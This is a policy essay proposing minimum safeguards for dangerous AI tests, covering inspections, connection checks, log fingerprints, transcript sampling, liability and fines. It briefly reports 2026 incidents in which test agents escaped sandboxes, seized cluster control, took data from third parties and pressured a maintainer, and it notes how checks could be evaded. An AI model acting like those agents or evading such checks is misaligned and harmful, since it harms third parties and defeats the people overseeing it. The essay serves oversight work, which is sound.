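**Accredited auditors** can see confidential records under a duty of secrecy and report only whether the tester complied. Companies already have their accounts and information security audited, and Illinois will require an AI audit from 2028. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings about the July incident, so at least one developer will open sensitive records to an outsider it hires.

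The reliability of an audit depends on the auditor's skill and independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But an auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the company chooses and pays them. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the company itself.

Refusing payment reduces the pressure on auditors but doesn't remove it. Wijk and colleagues took no money from OpenAI, although they accepted free computing credits. They say METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about damaging those relations.

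In an **on-site inspection**, the inspector reads the records on the developer's premises and leaves with only notes. The inspector can learn in detail what happened in a run, but has to know whether the developer has produced all the relevant records.

The review at OpenAI shows how an inspector can test whether a company has supplied the relevant records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of that selection, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some from the first set. The reviewers then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

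An inspector could use the same method elsewhere, for example by picking connections from a network log and looking for them in the transcripts. The method works only if the two records come from separate systems and nobody has altered either.

Working on site also makes the inspector dependent on the developer's computers. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI to raise the limits on how fast they could use its model and switch off filters that interfered with the analysis. A regulator could avoid some of this dependence by bringing its own analysis model on a machine that then stays in the building.

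**A connection check** tests the environment directly. It could work like this:

1. The regulator publishes a short program, which developers can read before they agree to run it.
2. The inspector picks test environments at random, with little or no notice.
3. The program repeats the tester's own check before a run, from the sandbox and from each approved service, but tries to reach a server that the regulator controls instead of a public website.
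4. The inspector records which attempts got through.

The result is a list of passes and failures, which contains almost nothing a competitor could use. However, the regulator's server might receive no message because nobody ran the program. The inspector therefore has to watch it run, and should first try it on an online machine to make sure it works.

A pass shows only that the routes the program tried were closed when it ran. An agent may still find an unknown flaw, or an engineer may open a connection the next day. The developer might also keep a separate, compliant environment to show inspectors. Running the check at the start of every covered test and logging the result would make this deception harder, because the inspector could compare the log with what they find on an unannounced visit.

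Developers already run their own checks, but none of the laws discussed earlier gives a regulator an explicit right to run one. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A connection check should be repeatable, since two inspectors who run it on the same set-up should get the same answer.

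**Log fingerprints** show whether anyone has changed a record. The chain of fingerprints that the floor requires would protect the whole log, but an inspector would have to go through every entry to check it. A variant called a Merkle tree lets the inspector check a single run.

The logging system computes a fingerprint for each run, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until only one is left. Each day, the developer sends that final fingerprint to the regulator with the number of runs it covers. Later, the inspector picks a run. The developer provides that run's log and the partner fingerprint at each level of the tree, and the inspector uses them to recalculate the final fingerprint. If it matches the one the regulator holds, the log hasn't changed since the developer sent the fingerprint. The inspector can check this without seeing any of the other logs. For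 *n* runs, the check takes about log₂ *n* partner fingerprints, or 18 for the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search.

The developer must submit the fingerprint before the inspector chooses a run. Otherwise, the developer could see which run was chosen and edit the log before submitting the fingerprint.

Fingerprints would have helped the reviewers at OpenAI. Their copy of the message board dated from 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator control of the cluster that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way but could not rule it out. A fingerprint lodged on each earlier day would have shown whether that day's entries had changed.

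Website security already depends on this technique, since browsers use public logs built on Merkle trees to expose fraudulent certificates. No AI regulator seems to use it yet, but the mathematics is old and the software is free. The technique can't show that every run has an entry, but the inspector can look for missing runs by comparing the number of entries against the usage records of the servers that run the model.

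**Cryptographic proofs** could eventually show which model took a test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. An inspector could use such a proof to check that a developer had not replaced a dangerous model's transcripts with a safer model's. Anthropic suggests the method could help verify compliance with rules that slow down AI development.

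The main obstacle is the computing overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times. If that figure compares a proof with an ordinary response, proving one response in every thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to the total computation, which might be tolerable for spot checks. But the proof would not show whether the sandbox was offline or whether anyone was watching.

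**Hardware proofs** are more developed. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, and cloud companies already sell this feature to customers who don't want to have to trust the provider. A regulator could use it to confirm that a sandbox started with approved settings, but the signature doesn't cover the routers and cables outside the machine. Researchers have also repeatedly defeated these protections when they had physical access to the hardware, which the developer would have as its owner. Using such chips to police AI tests is still at the research stage.

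The methods would have performed very differently in the two 2026 cases where the tester meant to keep its agents offline.

| Method | Anthropic and Irregular: machines online by mistake | OpenAI: a way out through the software store |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed statement** | No, since both companies believed it | Probably not |
| **Auditor** | Only if the auditor tried the connection | Probably, if the auditor read the incident records from early July |
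| **On-site reading** | Yes, but after the harm | Yes, from the records of May and June |
| **Connection check** | Yes, before the first run | Only by asking what the store itself could reach |
| **Log fingerprints** | No, but they would protect the evidence | No, but they would protect the evidence |
| **Cryptographic or hardware proof** | No | Unlikely |

AISI's incident doesn't fit this table because AISI opened the connection on purpose. A connection check would have found an open route, and the inspector would have asked who approved it and for which models.

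### How many transcripts an inspector must read

Suppose 1% of a developer's runs break the rules and an inspector reads *n* runs chosen at random. If the developer has many runs, the chance that the sample includes no bad runs is about 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad run. A small team could read that many with some help from software.

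Rare failures are much harder to find. When *K* of *N* runs are bad, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴷ. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, an inspector would have to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. (This is fewer than the 70,000 clean runs that a tester would need to show that a model's rate is below Anthropic's, because here the inspector is drawing from a fixed pile that shrinks with each transcript.)

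Even a random sample of 55,000 runs would probably miss at least one of the three incidents. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, while the other two incidents involved one run each. The sample has a 39% chance of including each of those single runs, and about a 13% chance of including runs from all three incidents.

This could be expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, 300 transcripts would cost around $90,000 and 55,000 about $17 million. Their transcripts were exceptionally long, often many millions of tokens each, so ordinary ones should be far cheaper. But agents have caused the most trouble in long runs.

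Checking environments can find faults with much less work than reading transcripts. Suppose a developer has 100 exercises and runs each one 100 times. One exercise has an open connection, and one in ten of its runs harms someone. That makes ten harmful runs among 10,000, and an inspector would have to read about 2,600 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. The inspector could instead run 100 connection checks, one for each exercise. The connection is open in every run of the faulty exercise, whether or not an agent uses it, so a working check should find it the first time and can do so before anyone is harmed.

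Inspectors should check environments first and sample transcripts second. They still need the transcripts because a connection check can't show that a monitor ignored an alert or that an agent misused access it was allowed to have. At AISI's rate of ten bad runs in 122, an inspector would need to read only 31 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding a bad run.

For rarer problems, the inspector can test the developer's own scanning software. The floor already requires an automated scan of every transcript. The inspector could plant 20 transcripts containing known violations and count how many the scanner flags. If the scanner flags all 20, the inspector can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of violations of that kind. The planted examples have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when agents keep behaving in new ways. This test would not have helped with Anthropic's January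 incident, because the company's first search had missed the whole set of runs. Comparing the list of scanned runs with the list of lodged fingerprints would reveal any runs that were never scanned.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have let reviewers see

At OpenAI, the three reviewers from METR and Redwood Research could ask for data but could not search the company's systems. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the research prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers had to take OpenAI's word on several points, including that the transcripts were unredacted, although they noticed nothing that suggested otherwise. The terms of the review allowed them to describe its scope and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

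METR has had a longer relationship with Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that the public never saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic had the right to veto their entire *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it made no redactions. Other companies have tried something similar. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

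The most extensive access so far produced the heaviest redactions. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

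METR published its conclusions without difficulty, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that this information could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

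This assessment was about the pace of research, which is among the things an AI company most wants to hide. An inspection of sandboxes should run into far fewer problems with secrecy. But the episode shows why someone outside the company needs to see the full record. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2", and in the private version that it had plausibly exceeded that factor. Someone with only the public report could not have compared the two. After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

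### Who should decide on redactions

In both reviews, the company under review decided what the public could read. The reviewers' main protection was their right to disclose that something was missing.

In November, the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

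Minimum safeguards should start from Byrne's distinction between what the regulator may see and what the public may see. A company's fear of its competitors is a good reason to withhold information from the public, but not from the regulator. The regulator should see everything that bears on compliance without redactions, on the developer's premises if necessary.

The company, outside reviewers or a regulator could plausibly decide what to publish. The company knows best which details would help a rival, but it has an interest in hiding its failures. Outside reviewers know which evidence their conclusions depend on, but they may misjudge its commercial value and may need the company's goodwill. A regulator is less affected by these problems, but it may be too cautious or too slow.

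American law already has some useful models. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can publish a company's trade secrets when necessary to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company a chance to object.

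A floor could combine the two in this way:

The tester may propose redactions to an inspection report, and must give a reason for each. The regulator decides on them within 30 days, and the tester may appeal to a judge before publication. No one may redact the inspector's conclusion or the statement of whether hidden evidence affected it. If a safeguard failed, the report must also keep the fact that it failed, how long the failure lasted and who noticed it.

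The appeal in clause 2 is important because publication can't be undone. Developers may object that clause 3 would embarrass them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all published this kind of information about themselves, and it revealed very little about how their models work.

### Managed access and Article 78

Arms inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member state. Chemical companies feared that inspectors would take their trade secrets, and governments had military secrets to protect. Negotiators therefore agreed on **managed access**, which lets the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may also limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present, and may ask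 inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

In return, a state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding has nothing to do with chemical weapons. This duty is the most useful part for AI tests. A developer could refuse to show an inspector a test question or a line of reasoning, but would have to prove compliance another way, such as with network records from the same run.

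The other measures carry over fairly easily. A connection check is like a chemical analysis that shows only whether a substance is present. Inspectors can choose environments at random, as they do with buildings, and software can mask parts of a transcript.

The Convention is only a partial model for AI inspections, which need shorter notice and protected logs. The Convention can allow several days to pass before inspectors get inside because a chemical plant takes a long time to clean and can leave traces that a laboratory will find. An engineer can close a network connection in seconds, and only a log will show that it was ever open. States also have little experience with challenge inspections, the strictest form of managed access. Inspectors have visited industrial plants thousands of times under the Convention's routine procedures, but no state requested a challenge inspection in its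 first 25 years.

Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, authorities and others who apply the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties also cover information that developers of general-purpose models hand over under the Act.

Article 78 also provides for a form of on-site inspection. When police or immigration authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read them or obtain a copy. A drafter could extend this arrangement to transcripts from covered tests.

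Secrecy rules can also be too strict. Arnold and Llerena object that some American state laws restrict what states may do with information from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, even when another authority could act on it. They point to Article 78(5), which permits confidential exchanges with countries outside the EU that have signed a suitable agreement. Minimum safeguards should allow such exchanges too, at least for the warning signs of an attack that crosses borders.

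### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a test environment that the developer didn't show the inspector. Insiders are probably the best source on staged inspections, missing runs and statements that an officer signed without checking. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It isn't clear that the law would have protected a team member who reported this outside the company, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone wanted to.

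SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. But an open connection in one hacking test may not amount to a catastrophic risk. The engineer who set up the sandbox may not count as a covered employee, and someone who works for an external evaluator probably doesn't.

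A floor would help protect people who report failures by making more of those failures illegal. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, allows a person to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. If no law requires isolation, a badly isolated test may not violate anything. A floor that required isolation would give a report of such a test a much stronger claim to protection.

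The minimum safeguards should therefore cover contractors and evaluators' staff, override confidentiality agreements, and let people report a breach without proving that it was dangerous. Developers will worry about employees leaking secrets. A secure channel to the regulator addresses most of that concern, particularly if a whistleblower only has to tell an inspector where to look, for example by giving a date and a run number. An employee can report that a machine was online without copying model weights.

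### If someone hacks the regulator

A body that collects secrets from several AI companies would be an obvious target. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make money. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car near the headquarters of the organisation that runs chemical weapons inspections.

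AI evaluators have already had smaller security incidents. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames.

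The best protection is for the regulator to hold as little information as possible. Signed statements, pass or fail results and fingerprints would be of little use to a thief. Transcripts can stay with the developer, and inspectors have no reason to take model weights anywhere. When a regulator needs copies for an enforcement case, it can keep them encrypted on an offline machine and delete them when the case ends.

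The regulator still depends on the developer to preserve the evidence. Fingerprints can prove that a log has changed or gone missing, but they can't restore it. For the most dangerous tests, the developer could store an encrypted copy of the log with a third organisation that does not have the key, so a thief would have to break into two places to read the copy.

The regulator's own software also needs protection. An attacker who altered the connection check could get malicious code into the test environments of every developer that ran the altered version. The regulator should keep the check's code short, publish it and sign each version, and developers should run the check without giving it any passwords.

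## Who is bound, who sets the details and what follows a breach

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Anthropic supplied the models and the prompts, and Irregular supplied the machines that both companies wrongly believed were offline. A law that required only "the tester" to isolate the machines would have left it unclear which company had that duty.

### Who carries the duty

The law could hold one party responsible for every safeguard (sole responsibility), hold each party responsible only for its own part (shared), or hold each party responsible for all of them and let the parties divide the cost afterwards (joint).

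| Responsibility | Who would have answered for Anthropic's open connection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Sole, on the developer** | Anthropic | The developer may not control the machines, and the evaluator has less reason to check them. |
| **Shared** | Whoever had agreed to secure the network, or possibly nobody if the agreement was unclear | Each party can assume that the other has dealt with a problem. |
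| **Joint** | Both companies | A small evaluator could face a bill for damage by a much larger company's model. |

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It was describing its approach to the engineering and did not accept sole legal responsibility.

It is still a good working rule for each company to assume that nobody else will catch a mistake, because it then has to look for mistakes itself. If both companies do this, the machines get checked twice. Joint responsibility gives both a legal reason to check.

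International nuclear treaties, by contrast, make a plant's operator liable for almost all accident damage, so victims know whom to sue. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that operators who fail to secure a plant remain liable for harm others cause. This works because one company runs a reactor, whereas the developer and the evaluator often divide control of an AI test.

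The minimum safeguards should also bind evaluators, because developers often use the same ones. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that three AI labs had shared one evaluation vendor. If only developers had duties, each would have to discover that vendor's mistakes separately.

A cloud company usually rents out machines without knowing what its customers do with them. If it were responsible for every AI test, it might inspect all its customers' work or refuse to host testers. It should have to preserve its records and cut a connection when the tester or regulator asks. It should be responsible for isolation only if it sold isolation as part of the service.

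A clause on responsibility could read:

Before a covered test, the developer and the evaluator must agree in writing which of them will lead. If they do not, the developer is the lead. The lead signs the statement of compliance. Each must check the test's outside connections and may not rely on the other's result. Each is liable to a harmed third party for the whole loss, but the evaluator's liability is capped at the amount of insurance the regulator requires it to hold, unless it was reckless.

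The developer is liable by default because it decides whether to supply a model with its safeguards off, and it can usually afford to pay. The insurance limit protects small evaluators without reducing what the victim is owed, since the developer still owes the full amount.

### Government testers, universities and small firms

**Government testers** should have to meet the same safeguards as other testers. AISI's agent pressured an open-source maintainer, who was no better off for the test being run by a public body. But British statutes don't normally bind government departments, including the one AISI belongs to, unless Parliament makes that clear. American law also protects the federal government from many lawsuits over officials' policy choices, which might include a decision to allow internet access. The minimum safeguards should therefore name government testers explicitly.

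Fining government testers would mostly move public money from one account to another. Orders to stop, published findings and compensation for victims make more sense. The regulator should also be separate from these testers. This could soon matter in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

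**Universities** would be exempt for most of their work because it uses models too weak to harm outsiders. A university that tests the strongest models should follow the full rules, but few university laboratories can pay someone to watch a test run overnight. Those that can't could use a facility that someone else maintains.

That facility should preferably be public. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service deter independent safety research by threatening researchers with bans or legal action. Researchers who depended on a developer's own facility might be even more reluctant to criticise that developer.

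**Small firms** are harder to accommodate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill that adds a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer. That threshold may suit a duty to publish safety policies, but it is a poor fit for minimum safeguards because a ten-person company can leave a test machine online as easily as a large one can.

Small firms should get help with costs instead of weaker safeguards. The regulator could publish a ready-made sandbox built on free software such as Inspect, and accept a one-page statement from any firm that uses it unchanged. A developer that commissions a test should pay for the test's safeguards. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which critiques OpenAI's June proposal for a federal AI law, Khan (2026) similarly argues that whether audits shut out start-ups depends on where the threshold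 is set and who pays.

### Statute, agency rule or technical standard

Legislators can write the details into the statute, let an agency make rules, or require testers to follow a technical standard that an expert body maintains.

| | Speed of revision | Legal certainty | Expertise | Exposure to industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | Slow, since each change needs a new law | High | Usually low | Lobbying, mostly while the bill is before the legislature |
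| **Agency rule** | Often a year or more in the United States | Good if the statute clearly grants the power | Depends on whom the agency can hire | Continuous, but companies' formal comments are public |
| **Technical standard** | Potentially a few months | Weaker, especially if the text keeps changing | High | Greatest, because companies employ many of the experts |

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, set out the timetable for an American agency to make a rule. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review the proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. That makes 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer comments. A complicated rule may need 180 days for comments alone.

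An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions needs separate approval. Mark and Scher say approval can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects agents to be much more capable within six months, so a rule could be out of date before it takes effect.

Congress can exempt an agency from some of these steps. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", and Mark and Scher cite a 2012 finding that agencies issued about a third of federal rules without prior notice. But courts read this exception narrowly. One judge blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because the agency had used the exception improperly.

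An agency also needs clear authority. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to regulate AI capabilities in general. Minimum safeguards for tests are narrower, but Congress should still explicitly authorize the agency to set requirements for isolation, monitoring and logging, because a vague power to "promote AI safety" would invite a lawsuit.

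Technical standards bring in people who understand sandboxes, but many of them work for the companies the standard would govern. Khan warns that a neutral statute that relies on industry-written benchmarks is "in effect, an industry regime". She recommends published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say over the text.

A statute that names the 2026 edition of a standard may force testers to follow outdated advice, while one that names "the latest edition" lets a private committee change the law. An agency could avoid both problems by adopting each new edition after a short public review.

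The rules should probably be divided among the statute, the agency and the standard. The statute should contain the main duties, the definitions and a few defaults, such as no outside connections without a permit. The agency should set figures that will need revising, such as how quickly staff must answer an alert. The standard should describe accepted ways to build a sandbox, but testers should remain free to show that another method works just as well.

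Definitions belong in the statute because agencies can take years to settle them. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The defaults should apply almost immediately. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Checking whether a machine is online doesn't take that long. Khan warns Congress not to cancel state laws before a federal replacement is working. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three main bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws.

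### Outcome-based and prescriptive rules

An outcome-based rule sets the result and lets the tester decide how to achieve it:

> The tester must ensure that no agent in a covered test enters a third party's systems without permission.

A prescriptive rule tells the tester what to do:

> Before each batch of runs, the tester must try to reach an outside server from the sandbox and from every service the sandbox can contact. The tester may not start the batch if any attempt succeeds.

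The outcome-based clause would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and it won't go out of date when agents find new ways to escape. But a regulator can usually prove a breach only after it has harmed someone. Testers may also misjudge what they need to do, as all three did.

An inspector can check compliance with the prescriptive clause before any harm occurs. The clause would have stopped Anthropic's exercises at once, though it could have missed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's software store. Prescriptive rules can also encourage people to stop thinking once they have filled in the form. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

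The mandatory minimum should prescribe checks that are easy to carry out and verify, and use an outcome-based duty for everything else. Passing the checks should not excuse a tester who had other reasons to expect trouble, as OpenAI did in July.

### Stop orders and fines

The regulator's most urgent power is to order a halt when an agent may still be attacking someone. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency halting powers almost at once. Stopping every test at a company would also delay useful safety work, so an order under the minimum safeguards should cover only the faulty environment and anything that shares its services, and should lapse after perhaps 14 days unless a judge extends it.

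Fines matter more for testers who might otherwise ignore the law. The amounts vary widely across existing laws and bills. State penalties run from $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill that would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for denying the government access to a model for testing. The AI Kill Switch Act's penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

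A simple example shows how much the amount matters. **Apart from the fines, every figure in it is an assumption:**

- A large developer runs covered tests all year.
- Compliance costs $3 million a year: $1.5 million for five people to keep one monitoring post staffed day and night, $800,000 for two engineers, and $700,000 for computing and storage.
- If the developer ignores the floor, the regulator has a 20% chance of catching it that year.
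- If it complies, it pays no fine.

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A developer that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine is more than $3 million.

| Fine if caught | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $200,000 | Ignore the floor |
| $3 million, once | $600,000 | Ignore the floor |
| $100,000 a day for 150 days | $3 million | No difference |
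| $20 million for one day | $4 million | Comply |

The break-even fine is $15 million. If more frequent inspections raised the chance of detection to 40%, the break-even fine would fall to $7.5 million, so a regulator that inspects more often can deter violations with a smaller fine. The example ignores lawsuits, damage to reputation and the wish to behave well, all of which make compliance more attractive.

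Fines should rise with revenue. A $15 million fine would close many small evaluators, while a $1 million fine would already let one break even by complying if it could do so for $200,000 using the ready-made sandbox. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $500 million, 3% is $15 million.

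Daily fines give testers a reason to find faults early, but they could discourage a tester that has just discovered an old fault, as Anthropic did in August, from reporting it. The law should not fine testers for the days before the discovery if they kept up the required monitoring and reported the fault promptly.

The Senate bill also gives a company notice and seven days to comply before the government enforces the fine. Seven days is reasonable for supplying a missing document but too long for closing an open internet connection. In July, OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face about three days after regaining internet access.

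### Compensation and protection for prompt reporting

Fines go to the government, so the victim needs a separate right to compensation. The mandatory minimum should let a harmed third party recover the cost of investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and repairing systems, even if there was no physical damage. The third party should not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. The SAFE AI Act similarly makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

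OpenAI's June proposal would preserve liability for "severe harms" but doesn't define the term. Khan objects that liability usually depends on whether someone behaved carelessly, and that a test based on severity leaves other significant harms without a remedy. Hugging Face might have had no claim under the proposal.

The law must also specify whether a tester that met the minimum safeguards can still owe compensation. Making compliance a complete defence would encourage testers to comply, but it would leave victims to bear their losses whenever the safeguards proved inadequate. It would also give testers little reason to do more than the minimum.

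American courts have long been reluctant to treat common practice as sufficient care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was liable for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats didn't have one. In ordinary negligence cases, complying with the minimum safeguards should count only as evidence of care. Under the new right to compensation, compliance should protect the tester from fines but not from having to pay the victim's direct costs.

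Testers also need a reason to admit what happened. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, as other testers may have done. "There are victims of these models we might not know about," Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne told The Next Web.

Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. That would work well for near misses, but when a test harms someone, the victim has to know whose agent was responsible.

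Aviation offers a better model for actual intrusions. An American pilot who breaks a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a programme run by NASA. Under mandatory minimum safeguards, a tester that made an honest mistake could avoid a fine if it stopped the run, kept the logs, and told the regulator and the victim within 24 hours of discovering the problem. It would still owe compensation. A tester that ignored an alert or hid evidence should get no protection from fines.

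Making reports routine would also help, because a company that files several a year has less to fear from the next one. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, even if nobody was harmed.

### Does a floor reward companies that don't test?

The main objection to a floor is that a company can avoid it by testing less, so careful companies would pay more than careless ones. In the example above, a developer that cancelled its covered tests would save $3 million in safeguards as well as the cost of the tests, and would not risk a fine. It could then release a model without knowing what the model can do.

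This is a strong objection to minimum safeguards on their own. The best reply is to add **a separate duty to test**, which would require the developer of a powerful model to measure its dangerous capabilities before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. The EU's AI Act already requires evaluations of the most powerful models on its market. External evaluators could still stop testing, but developers would have to find and pay someone to do the work.

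A developer could satisfy that duty with a half-hearted test, so the law would have to require a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities, including tests without the public product's filters. This requirement should take effect no later than the minimum safeguards. Otherwise, not testing will be the cheapest lawful choice for companies until it does.

**Protection for good-faith reporting** removes another reason to avoid tests. A company that tests for problems is more likely to find them, so a law that fined every discovery would penalize testing.

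Finally, **comparable runs should face equal rules even if nobody calls them tests**. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the rules by relabeling a hacking exercise as training or as routine use by its staff. The floor already covers training with tools. The separate rules for everyday internal work should be as strong as the floor when an agent has the same tools and lacks the same filters.

These measures would remove most of the advantage of not testing. Some voluntary research would probably still disappear, especially at small organisations that are not legally required to test. Public facilities and ready-made sandboxes would reduce that loss, though it is hard to say by how much.

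### Moving tests abroad

A company can move a test to another country much more easily than it can move its staff, since it may only need to rent different servers. Minimum safeguards that applied only to machines inside one country would therefore be easy to avoid.

Whether the law applies should instead depend on which company runs the test and which model is tested. It could cover any test by a company based in the country, and any test of a model that its developer sells there. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that put models on the EU market. Inspectors can't simply enter a building abroad, but a regulator could make access to the test records a condition of selling the model.

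The rules would not reach a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country, even if its agents attacked someone there. Only agreements between governments could change that. Such agreements would also help testers that work across borders, as AISI does when it tests American models. If each country accepted the other's inspections, an evaluator wouldn't have to prove the same thing twice.

### Constitutional objections in the United States

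AI companies have begun to argue that regulation violates their First Amendment right to free speech. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act". xAI also says the law would force it to change its model's training, instructions and outputs, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

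Mark and Scher examine this kind of argument for laws that license the release of models or classify AI research as secret. They did not consider minimum safeguards for tests, but much of their reasoning applies. They think the First Amendment probably protects the training programs that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose appearance may express something while its fire exits only serve a function. A sandbox is much more like the fire exits, because it is there to serve a function.

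The level of protection also depends on what a law targets. Courts are most suspicious of laws that single out particular subjects or opinions. If a law applies regardless of the speaker's message, it needs only a substantial connection to an important public interest. Mark and Scher cite several cases in which courts upheld rules about what software does. A requirement to keep an agent off other people's computers should pass that test fairly easily.

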